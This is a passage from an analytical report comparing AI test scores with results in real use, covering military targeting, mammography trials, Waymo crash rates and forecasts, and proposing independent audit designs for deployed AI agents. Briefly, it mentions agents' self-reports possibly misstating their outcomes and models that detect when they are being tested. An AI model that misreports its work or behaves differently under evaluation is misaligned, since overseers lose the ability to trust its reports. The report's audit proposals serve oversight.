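Approval by a human reviewer is also weak evidence that a target was right. One officer told Manson about agreeing with an algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Even careful reviewers will repeat an error if they rely on the same outdated record as the software.

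A detection can be correct and still lead to a wrongful strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that the men inside were farm workers on their way home; two died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was right, the attack killed civilians, but Maven's detection would still count as correct in a test of vehicle detection. This case connects AI to a disputed strike more directly than anything published about Minab, though the commander made the decision to attack.

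### American rules for testing

Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. Manson considers the wording vague and thinks it implies supervision more than a human decision on each strike. The phrase sets no limit on how often a system may be wrong.

The Pentagon's chief AI office has published detailed guidelines for testing AI models. However, the department lacks an active collection of benchmarks based on military work, according to *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS found that only about 2 percent of studies on benchmarks for language models concerned defense, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biological threats. It recommends tests in degraded, changing conditions, and trials that compare the same task with and without AI. Such a comparison would be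 much more informative than Maven's 60 percent figure, because the military uses Maven together with analysts.

Shoker and Dorsey argue that the Pentagon has put AI targeting aids into use without transparent testing. They want the Pentagon to show before deployment that soldiers can use these tools lawfully under time pressure, and to let independent reviewers examine both the software and its users. Outsiders can't tell whether secret tests are better than the public record suggests.

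The Pentagon also has fewer people who might catch mistakes. Hegseth cut the independent test office, and the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. The Pentagon reports that the center developed a map layer for Maven showing the civilian environment, and that an AI assistant cut the time needed to check such information by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified these claims, and that saving time does not necessarily improve accuracy.

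American doctrine includes a review of the intelligence behind a target, called vetting, but makes it optional for commanders, according to The Decoder. Central Command reviewed its targets before the attack on Iran, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for the site in Minab.

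## When do field results match the test, and where does the bombing comparison fail?

In a Swedish trial, breast screening with AI support found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. In four American cities, Waymo's driverless taxis had about a third as many crashes per mile as human drivers. Both results come from real use, so AI doesn't always disappoint outside the test. The comparison with bombing is also limited because most AI systems face no enemy, and one air campaign can't show how often new technologies fall short.

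### Breast screening

The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored each woman's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this cut the reading work by 44 percent and raised the number of cancers detected by 29 percent.

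Radiologists could have saved that time by missing more cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 cases against 93. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20 percent, and it narrowly succeeded. AusDoc's headline nonetheless presents the 12 percent drop as an established effect.

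The evidence is better for the gain in sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, which is consistent with the reported 29 percent increase. Sensitivity would have risen to 78 percent even if interval cancers had not fallen, so most of the gain came from the extra detections. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

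Germany's PRAIM study was larger but had a weaker design. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Software from Vara tagged some examinations as normal. If a radiologist passed an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, the software prompted a second look. After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 5.7 to 30.8). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

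The adjustment mattered a great deal, because the radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the examinations tagged normal and then switched to another program for the rest, so the AI group had too many easy cases. Before adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was only 8 percent higher and its recall rate was 16 percent higher. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan during the study, and some of them worked for Vara. But they tested the new method with a placebo in place of the AI, and it correctly showed almost no effect. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance.

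These studies compare radiologists with and without AI, so they don't directly show whether the software did as well as in earlier tests. PRAIM allows a partial check. Using archived mammograms, Vara had set its software to tag about 60 percent of examinations as normal and flag 1.5 percent as highly suspicious. In use, the software tagged 56.7 percent as normal and flagged 1.5 percent.

Google's mammography system allows a fuller comparison. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first ran it on mammograms that British clinics had taken in 2015 and 2016, then on 9,266 new cases at 12 London sites in 2023, without showing the doctors the results. Its AUROC, the measure used for the sepsis models, was 0.98 both times, although the live trial included only 73 cancers.

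The alert threshold did not carry over as well. The system flagged 11.3 percent of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. The problem was already visible in the old data, where the system flagged 10.9 percent of women scanned on a newer model of machine and 6.3 percent of those scanned on its predecessor. The software still ranked women by risk as well as before, but a clinic using the original threshold would have recalled far too many.

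Even the good test result depended on which cancers were included. On the archived mammograms, the system found 91 percent of the cancers that doctors had found at that screening. If the count also includes cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, the system found 54 percent and the first human reader found 44 percent.

### Driverless cars

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that car insurers fund. Human crash records come from the police, but companies must report even minor incidents involving automated cars to the federal government. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police.

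Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The 68 percent reduction is based on about 64 crashes, so the uncertainty from chance alone is roughly 61 to 76 percent.

The result also depends on the researchers' judgment that 22 percent of the incidents were, or might be, serious enough to report. If that share applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, it would have to rise to about 70 percent for the difference to disappear. An error that large seems unlikely. People never report about half of all crashes to the police, which biases the comparison in the other direction by making human drivers look safer than they are.

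There is no proving-ground score to compare with these figures. The nearest equivalent is Waymo's early road record, which later results could have contradicted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives the results after 7.1 million miles, and Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's latest claim. The insurance figures come from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

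| Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes with a reported injury | 80% lower |
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% lower |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for injury | 92% lower |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% lower |
| About 50 million | Crashes with an injury (Insurance Institute) | 81% lower |
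| About 50 million | Police-reportable crashes (Insurance Institute) | 68% lower |
| 271 million | Crashes with an injury (Waymo) | 82% lower |

The reduction in injury crashes barely changed while the mileage grew almost fortyfold. The Insurance Institute's figure is very close to Waymo's own, which makes Waymo's easier to believe. When the claims researchers compared Waymo only with newer cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were still 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injuries.

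Waymo's cars did have some advantages. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), relays several of the study's caveats. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Its cars were also empty for nearly half their miles, so there were fewer people to injure. But even if the empty miles had halved Waymo's rate of injury crashes, correcting for them would leave that rate about 62 percent below the human rate.

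Results also differed between cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Washington's *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (2026) reports that an insurance trade association wants data on the frequency, cost and causes of claims before its members price automated miles differently.

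### Rewriting a program that already works

AI coding agents have an unusual advantage when they rewrite an existing program, for example in a faster language. They can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and look for differences. If the new version is wrong on a share q of inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen inputs reveal no difference is:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − q)^n

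A test of 3,000 inputs has a 5 percent chance of missing a fault that affects one input in 1,000. So if all 3,000 outputs match, the error rate is probably below 0.1 percent, provided the inputs resemble those users will supply.

Zeng and colleagues did much the same on a small scale when they tested each new kernel inside the full model. That test was close to the actual job, so there was little room for a gap between test and field results.

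Matching output doesn't show whether the new code is secure or easy to maintain, and a faithful copy will reproduce the original's mistakes. A program without a predecessor is even harder to check. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) stresses the importance of independent evaluation for claims about software on that scale.

### What the successes have in common

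Each of these systems does a narrow job with an outcome that somebody can count, such as a confirmed cancer, a crash or a wrong output. The first Epic sepsis model also had a narrow job, but it failed partly because its developer and the hospitals disagreed about which patients had sepsis. There is less room for such disagreement about cancer, because a biopsy can confirm it.

The test cases also resembled those in the field. A mammogram in an archive is much like one taken today, apart from changes in the machines and the women who attend. Waymo gets a similar match by restricting the field, since it chooses which streets its cars drive on. An air force could have done the same by bombing only undefended targets in clear weather, but it would have left most of Germany's industry unbombed. Waymo's record therefore applies to the places where it operates, and a buyer who wants to use the cars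 elsewhere can be less certain of the results.

People also kept measuring after deployment and had a way to correct mistakes. Google's researchers noticed the high recall rate within about two weeks. In PRAIM, radiologists still read every examination, and they found 20 cancers among those the software had tagged normal. The good results came from the software combined with these checks, and a clinic that let the software clear women without a human reader would be using a different system. Eisemann and colleagues simulated that change, and detection remained 16.7 percent higher than with no AI, but a simulation can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the suspicious cases.

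Even Waymo's monitoring may not last. Teoh and colleagues think reading every incident report is unsustainable as the number of cars grows, and Carscoops quotes Teoh as saying that the present data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### When a test understates ability

A weak harness can hide much of what a model can do. GPT-5.4 solved 46 of 100 programming tasks with one try and all 100 with feedback. A bad threshold can also hide a system's ability. In its first two weeks in London, Google's mammography system seemed much worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue than it was.

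Flawed questions also hide progress among the best models. Suppose 16 percent of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct answer. A model that can solve 90 percent of such problems scores about 76 percent, and one that can solve 99 percent scores about 83. The second model fails a tenth as often in use, but on the benchmark it fails 17 percent of the tasks compared with the first model's 24.

A system's solo score can also fail to reflect what it adds to a team. Kelly and colleagues used the archived mammograms to simulate replacing one of two human readers with the AI. The human-AI pair found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that two humans had found. The AI was useful partly because it made different mistakes from the radiologists, which its solo score does not measure.

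Users may need time to learn, too. Eisemann and colleagues point out that their data came from the early stages of radiologists' use of AI, so the results might change with experience. The results might improve as radiologists learn which alerts to trust, or get worse if they stop looking carefully at anything the software marks normal.

### Underestimated scores and overestimated usefulness

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress. The forecasts included his own and those of AI researchers, company leaders and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events.

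| What was forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
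| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Todd's review is strong evidence that people underestimated how fast test scores would rise, but it does not show that a score is a good guide to usefulness. A forecaster who expected 32 percent on a mathematics test was far too pessimistic about the score. A buyer who saw the actual score, 94 percent, would still be far too optimistic to expect the model to do 94 percent of a mathematician's job.

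The table somewhat supports both. The two test scores were more than double what Todd expected, while use at work was about 1.4 times the usual forecast and the forecast for the wider economy was right. These measures have different scales and the forecasts came from different people, so the pattern is only suggestive. Slow effects on GDP could also mean companies have been slow to adopt a tool that already works well.

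Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score because customers are spending their own money. Forecasters also underestimated revenue. But customers may pay for a tool that fails often if its successes are valuable enough, so sales don't show how often it succeeds, just as the number of bombers built didn't show where their bombs fell.

### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). But they think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology, which will limit how fast it has effects. Their essay builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet.

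They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Their first evidence is an experiment in which leading AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Many papers by human researchers also fail peer review, so the rejections would be easier to interpret if compared with the results for ordinary human submissions.

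We have good reason to expect such a difference. When a program can check the answers, developers can train a model on millions of problems by rewarding its successes, and users can ask for ten answers and keep one that passes. Neither method works for a research plan or a business strategy. If this explanation is right, the gap between tests and field performance should be largest where nobody can quickly tell good work from bad.

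The best counterargument to Kapoor and colleagues' essay comes from the evidence on mathematics in Todd's review, which was published before the essay. Todd had expected AI to do much better on hard problems with known answers than at finding new ideas. But he reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, though formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important problems. If AI overcame one expected barrier so quickly, it may overcome the barrier between checkable and open-ended work just as quickly.

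Kapoor and colleagues could fairly answer that a proof can be checked, however original the idea behind it. The mathematical results show that AI can go beyond problems people have already solved, but they provide little evidence about work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

The Remote Labor Index, in which human judges assess AI's attempts at paid freelance projects, is a better test of the dispute. Its top score rose from 2.5 percent in late 2025 to 15.8 percent in July 2026, while the top FrontierMath score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent in September. The gap between the two top scores doubled, from about 38 percentage points to 78. The ratio between them fell from 16 to 1 to about 6 to 1, but it is a poor guide here because a score of 40 percent can't rise sixfold. Odds of success allow for that ceiling, and the ratio between the two tests' odds roughly tripled.

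These two tests support the view that the gap is growing, though the mathematics score is two months newer. AI also improved quickly on both. A company deciding what to automate next year should not assume that AI will remain unable to do open-ended work just because it is further ahead at mathematics.

### Where the bombing comparison fails

German gunners were trying to ruin the bombers' aim, and their fire may explain most of the difference between practice and clear-weather combat. Most AI systems face no such opposition. A tumor does not change its appearance to fool a mammography system, and most users of AI want it to succeed. But cloud, unfamiliar targets and missions that failed before the bomb run also prevented a large share of hits, and those problems do have equivalents in AI.

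Fraud and computer security are closer to bombing because opponents have a reason to change their methods after the test. Suppose that software catches 95 percent of ordinary scams and 20 percent of a newer kind. If nine in ten scams in the test are ordinary, it catches 87.5 percent overall. Once criminals notice that the newer kind usually gets through and use it half the time, the same software catches 57.5 percent, even though the test result was accurate when the developers measured it.

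Bombing accuracy is also a distance on the ground. An analyst can scale it to another height, or use it to estimate how many bombs an attack on a power station would require. No formula converts ten extra points on a benchmark into hours saved or errors avoided. The closest measure to a CEP in AI evaluation is probably a crash rate per mile, which is one reason the evidence is much clearer for driverless cars than for office work. Still, the difference is smaller than it looks, because distance measured only where the bombs fell. The air forces found it much harder to determine how the damage affected German production.

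AI systems change faster than bombers did. American crews used the Norden sight from their first raids on Germany to the atomic bombs, so an accuracy figure from 1943 still described much the same equipment in 1944, though better tactics had improved the results. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM and replaced the underlying AI models three times. The MASAI trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Radiologists began using it in the trial in April 2021, and the final results came out in January 2026.

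That delay was unavoidable, since the researchers had to wait two years to learn which women developed interval cancers. But the best evidence often describes software that is now out of date. A gap measured on an old version may have closed, and a good result may not carry over to its replacement. General-purpose models' top score on freelance projects rose sixfold in under a year, so a figure from 2025 is a poor estimate of their gap now.

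AI users can also often see the result sooner, which makes mistakes easier to fix. A programmer can run new code within seconds, whereas a bomber crew flew home at night without knowing what it had hit. But quick feedback is far from universal, and doctors who used AI scribes were poor judges of whether the software had saved them time.

Precision bombing is famous partly because it fell so far short of its promises. Even if only one in five new military technologies had done so, the chance of finding at least one such failure among 30 would be more than 99 percent. A historian looking for a striking failure would find one whether failures were rare or common, so the bombing example is no evidence of how common they are. Satellite-guided bombs landed at least as close to their coordinates in later measurements as in early tests, and choosing them as the example would have suggested the opposite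 lesson. The same objection applies to breast screening and driverless cars, which this report includes because they went well. To estimate how often AI falls short, researchers would have to choose a set of systems before knowing the results and follow all of them.

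## What would an independent audit of deployed AI require?

To learn how well an AI system works in use, outsiders need to check a random sample of its real cases against a definition of success that nobody can change afterward. The main existing schemes don't do this. Most collect reports of crashes and other harm, which can expose a dangerous fault but can't show how often a system succeeds. The European Union will require companies to analyze the performance of their high-risk systems, but the companies will do the measuring.

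### What made the wartime audits work

Butt could challenge Bomber Command's claims because he had photographs as well as the crews' written reports. The AI equivalent of the photographs is a log that software creates automatically as each case happens. An AI agent's own summary of its work is more like a crew's report. Because a developer could edit or lose a log that it alone controls, the purchaser should keep a copy and compare it with records the AI can't write, such as bank payments or laboratory results.

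Auditors also need a full list of attempts. GAO's lowest estimates for the F-117 included planned strikes in which no bomb fell. For AI, the list has to include every task that users gave the system, even those that crashed, ran out of time or were passed to a person. METR's later research on programmers lacked such a list because some participants kept tasks out of the experiment.

Somebody has to define success before seeing the results. The F-117 wing relaxed its peacetime scoring rules during the Gulf War, so a bomb that hit the wrong bunker could count as a hit. An AI vendor might count a customer who gave up as satisfied. To prevent this, the parties can preregister the outcome before the audit period starts by giving an outsider a written definition of success and the rules for excluding cases.

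An AI auditor should be as independent of the developer as Butt was of Bomber Command. But *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside auditors may lack critical data, while internal ones may have conflicts of interest. An outside auditor with a legal or contractual right to the logs avoids much of this trade-off.

The findings then have to reach someone who can act on them, as Butt's report did when Churchill sent it to the head of the RAF. For AI, that could be a purchaser who can withhold payment or a regulator who can order a recall. For example, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, told self-driving car companies to fix a "clear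 pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles.

An audit of ordinary past cases also avoids the problem of models that detect when they are being tested, because nothing in a real case shows whether an auditor will later pick it.

### How many cases to check

Suppose a system fails seriously in a share p of its cases. The chance that n randomly chosen cases include no serious failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean sample:

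(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

An audit that finds no serious failures in 300 cases rules out only failure rates above about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher than that, a sample with no failures would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. A system that handles 100,000 conversations a month could therefore still have up to about 1,000 serious failures in that time.

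The bound rises quickly if the auditor finds any failures:

| Cases checked | No failures found | One found | Three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The size of the sample matters much more than the share of all cases it covers. A sample of 300 conversations is about as informative for a million as for 10,000, as long as the auditor picks them at random from the whole period. A sample from one quiet afternoon could miss every problem that appears when the system is busy.

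These bounds also assume that the checkers notice every serious failure. If they notice only a share s, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (s × n). For example, if checkers catch 80 percent of serious failures and find none in 300 cases, they can rule out only rates above 1.25 percent.

Random checks can't realistically measure very rare disasters. To show that fewer than one case in 100,000 ends in a death, an auditor would have to check about 300,000 cases and find no deaths. Reports of individual accidents are more useful here, because the people involved will usually notice a death.

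#### Claimed successes and abandoned attempts

Companies often learn about mistakes from complaints. But customers have no reason to complain about a wrong answer they believe, so the company's records will count it as a success. An auditor can find out how often this happens only by checking the answers recorded as successes.

The auditor has to read some of the abandoned attempts to judge whether they were failures. A user may have closed the window in frustration, or because the answer was all they needed. Vendors can raise their success rate by leaving these cases out, but counting them all as failures would understate the system's performance.

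### A worked example

Suppose an online shop uses a vendor's AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds. In one month, customers start 100,000 conversations. All figures in this example are made up.

Before the month begins, the shop, the vendor and an outside auditor agree on what counts as success. The agent succeeds if it did what the shop's policy required, the shop's records confirm it, and the customer did not come back about the same problem within 14 days. They define a serious failure as paying the wrong person, revealing another customer's data or misstating a customer's legal rights.

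The shop's website gives each conversation a number before the agent replies, so a crash can't remove it from the list. The log records the version of the model, the full conversation, every action the agent took and how the agent classified the outcome. The payment system separately records where each refund went. Every night the shop sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that won't match if anyone changes the log.

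After the month and the 14-day wait, the auditor uses random numbers to draw the sample of conversations. Neither the shop nor the vendor knows in advance which ones will be drawn, so they can't give those customers special treatment.

Two graders hired by the auditor judge each conversation separately, and a third settles disagreements. They see the conversation and the payment record, but not the agent's verdict or the vendor's name. To hide which conversations the AI handled, the auditor mixes in some handled by the shop's human staff, which also provides a comparison with people. The graders may still recognize the AI's writing style. The auditor also plants some conversations with known errors to measure what share of errors the graders catch.

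| How the agent classified the conversation | Conversations | Checked | Successful, according to the graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 70,000 | 600 | 90% |
| Customer left without a recorded outcome | 12,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Handed to a member of staff | 18,000 | 100 | 0%, by definition |

The vendor could advertise a success rate of 80 percent by leaving out the customers who left. The audited rate weights each group by its size:

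(0.70 × 90%) + (0.12 × 30%) + (0.18 × 0%) = 66.6%

The margin of error is about 1.8 points. The agent wrongly marked about 7,000 conversations as resolved, but it helped about 3,600 customers for whom it recorded no outcome.

Suppose the graders find no serious failure in any of the 1,000 cases. For the conversations marked resolved, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5 percent, which allows up to 350 serious failures. For the far fewer handovers, the bound is 3 percent, which allows up to 540. If the shop worries mostly about leaked data, the auditor should devote more of the audit to what the agent did before it handed customers over.

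The auditor then publishes the table, the definitions, the dates and model versions, any excluded cases, how often the graders agreed, how many planted errors they caught, and who paid for the audit. The conversations stay private.

The same design works for a coding agent if success is defined differently. The list would cover every task a programmer gave the agent, including those where the programmer gave up on the agent and finished by hand. A success could be a change that passes tests the agent has not seen and that nobody has to undo within 30 days. Graders would review the agent's changes alongside human ones without knowing who wrote which.

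### Which existing schemes measure performance?

The table includes the pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a testing program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory.

| Scheme | Who supplies the record | What it covers | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reports for automated driving | Manufacturers and operators | Failures only | NHTSA |
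| EU monitoring after sale | The system's provider | Performance | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |
| EU serious-incident reports | The system's provider | Failures only | National authorities and the AI Office |
| US medical-device reports | Mostly manufacturers | Failures only | Food and Drug Administration |
| ARIA pilot | Testers and annotators | Performance in staged use | Nobody is obliged to act |
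| Public incident databases | Journalists and members of the public | Failures only | Nobody is obliged to act |
| Proposed audits of leading AI companies | The companies, with outside checks | Mainly safety and security claims | Company boards and sometimes regulators |

#### Crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving fully automated driving or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person watches the road. The requirement applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to a hospital, an air bag inflated, or the car struck a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Less serious crashes of fully automated cars, such as those that probably caused more than $1,000 in damage, go into monthly reports, according to NHTSA's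 *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. A company with twice as many crashes as its rival may have driven ten times as far. Anyone who wants a crash rate per mile, such as the Insurance Institute's figures for Waymo, needs the mileage from another source.

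The counts also depend on how many crashes each company learns about, so a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more. Consumer Reports (2026) cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks after the crash, and of the other when federal investigators called a month after it happened. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require reporting from any manufacturer technically able to detect crashes.

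In June 2025, to reduce paperwork, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to confirm that they had no crashes in a given month. Now an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the company had no crashes or failed to report one. Still, the reports serve their stated purpose of helping NHTSA find safety defects.

#### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's rules come closer to requiring companies to measure performance. *Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. High-risk uses include hiring, education and policing, although police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data.

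Article 72 does not require an outsider to draw the sample or grade the cases. The European Commission must publish a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. If the template requires a count of all cases and a definition of success set in advance, auditors will have much better material to check.

In June, the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted amendments that delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments did not postpone Article 72 or the duty to report serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus* lists both as applicable since August 2, 2026, for some regulated products. But it is unclear how authorities could enforce either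 duty before the rules that define which systems are high-risk take effect.

Most systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their developers significantly change the design. A hospital or employer could therefore keep using an older system that nobody has to monitor under these rules. Providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

Enforcement is also at an early stage. The European Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that as of summer 2026 the final guidance had not appeared and only five countries had fully notified the Commission of their contact point for the Act. The Commission's AI Office has stronger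 new powers over the systems it supervises. It can order inspections, publish its decisions and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate.

#### Medical devices and incident databases

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about some malfunctions. These reports can reveal a dangerous fault, but they don't include the number of times doctors used the device safely. They are also poorly suited to software that misses a disease, because a woman whose cancer appears a year after a clear mammogram may never learn that software helped clear her. The Swedish screening trial could count such cases only because its researchers followed every woman.

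Public collections such as the AI Incident Database have the same limits and depend even more on publicity. They give a designer useful examples of what can go wrong, but a rise in reports could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it or that journalists have become more interested in it.

#### NIST's field tests

NIST's ARIA pilot measured performance, but in staged use. It tested three kinds of application: a travel planner, a meal planner and a guide to television shows that was supposed to avoid spoilers (NIST, 2025). Staff gave each one a fixed list of prompts, and human testers also used it for their own requests. In the examples below, a higher score means more risk, up to 10.

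| Application | Fixed prompts | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 2.80 |

The travel planner and television guide looked riskier when people used them freely, while the meal planner looked much safer. A likely reason is that the meal planner's fixed prompts were unusually difficult. In them, the user wanted hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with celiac disease, and then wanted the food to be as raw as possible. The human testers' scores also include their own opinions from questionnaires. Counting only the annotators' judgments gives 3.06, 3.58 and 3.56, which changes the sizes of the gaps but not their directions.

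The pilot did not meet the requirement for a definition fixed beforehand. NIST decided only after the testing which questions would count toward the score, though it says it could do this at the design stage in future. The pilot also gives purchasers no verdict to rely on, since ARIA is not a certification program, as GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes. But the comparison shows why a purchaser should not assume that a fixed list of prompts always overstates a system's performance.

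#### Proposed audits of AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts verify the safety and security claims of the companies with the most advanced models. Auditors would examine internal documents, interview staff and inspect the models themselves. The proposal covers the whole company, because harm can come from a stolen model or from one that only employees use.

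Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and recommend the second-lowest as the near-term goal for the leading companies. The lowest level, which matches the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, so they could benefit from more demand for audits.

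Such an audit would show whether a company's safeguards exist and work as it claims. It would not necessarily show how often the agent resolves a complaint for the online shop, because that also depends on the shop's policies and customers. The shop would still need to audit its own use of the agent.

Kim and colleagues tried a broader method on two working systems, a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool that a public agency used to allocate housing assistance. They interviewed the people involved at every stage and scored both the process and the results. This can help explain why a system fails, which a sample of outcomes often can't. They describe their evidence as early and do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better results.

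### Objections and replies

Privacy is the strongest objection to letting auditors read the logs, since customers may have told the agent about their health or debts. Removing names helps, but a grader may need them to check whether a refund went to the right person. Graders can read the records on the shop's own computers under a confidentiality agreement. Sampling 1,000 conversations also exposes far fewer people than releasing all 100,000.

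Companies also want to protect trade secrets. An audit of outcomes needs little secret information, because graders can judge a refund without knowing how the vendor trained its model. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would need much more, so they suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site, or having AI summarize it. How far an auditor can trust a summary depends on who controls the AI that writes it. If the company under audit controls it, the auditor is again relying on a record the company wrote.

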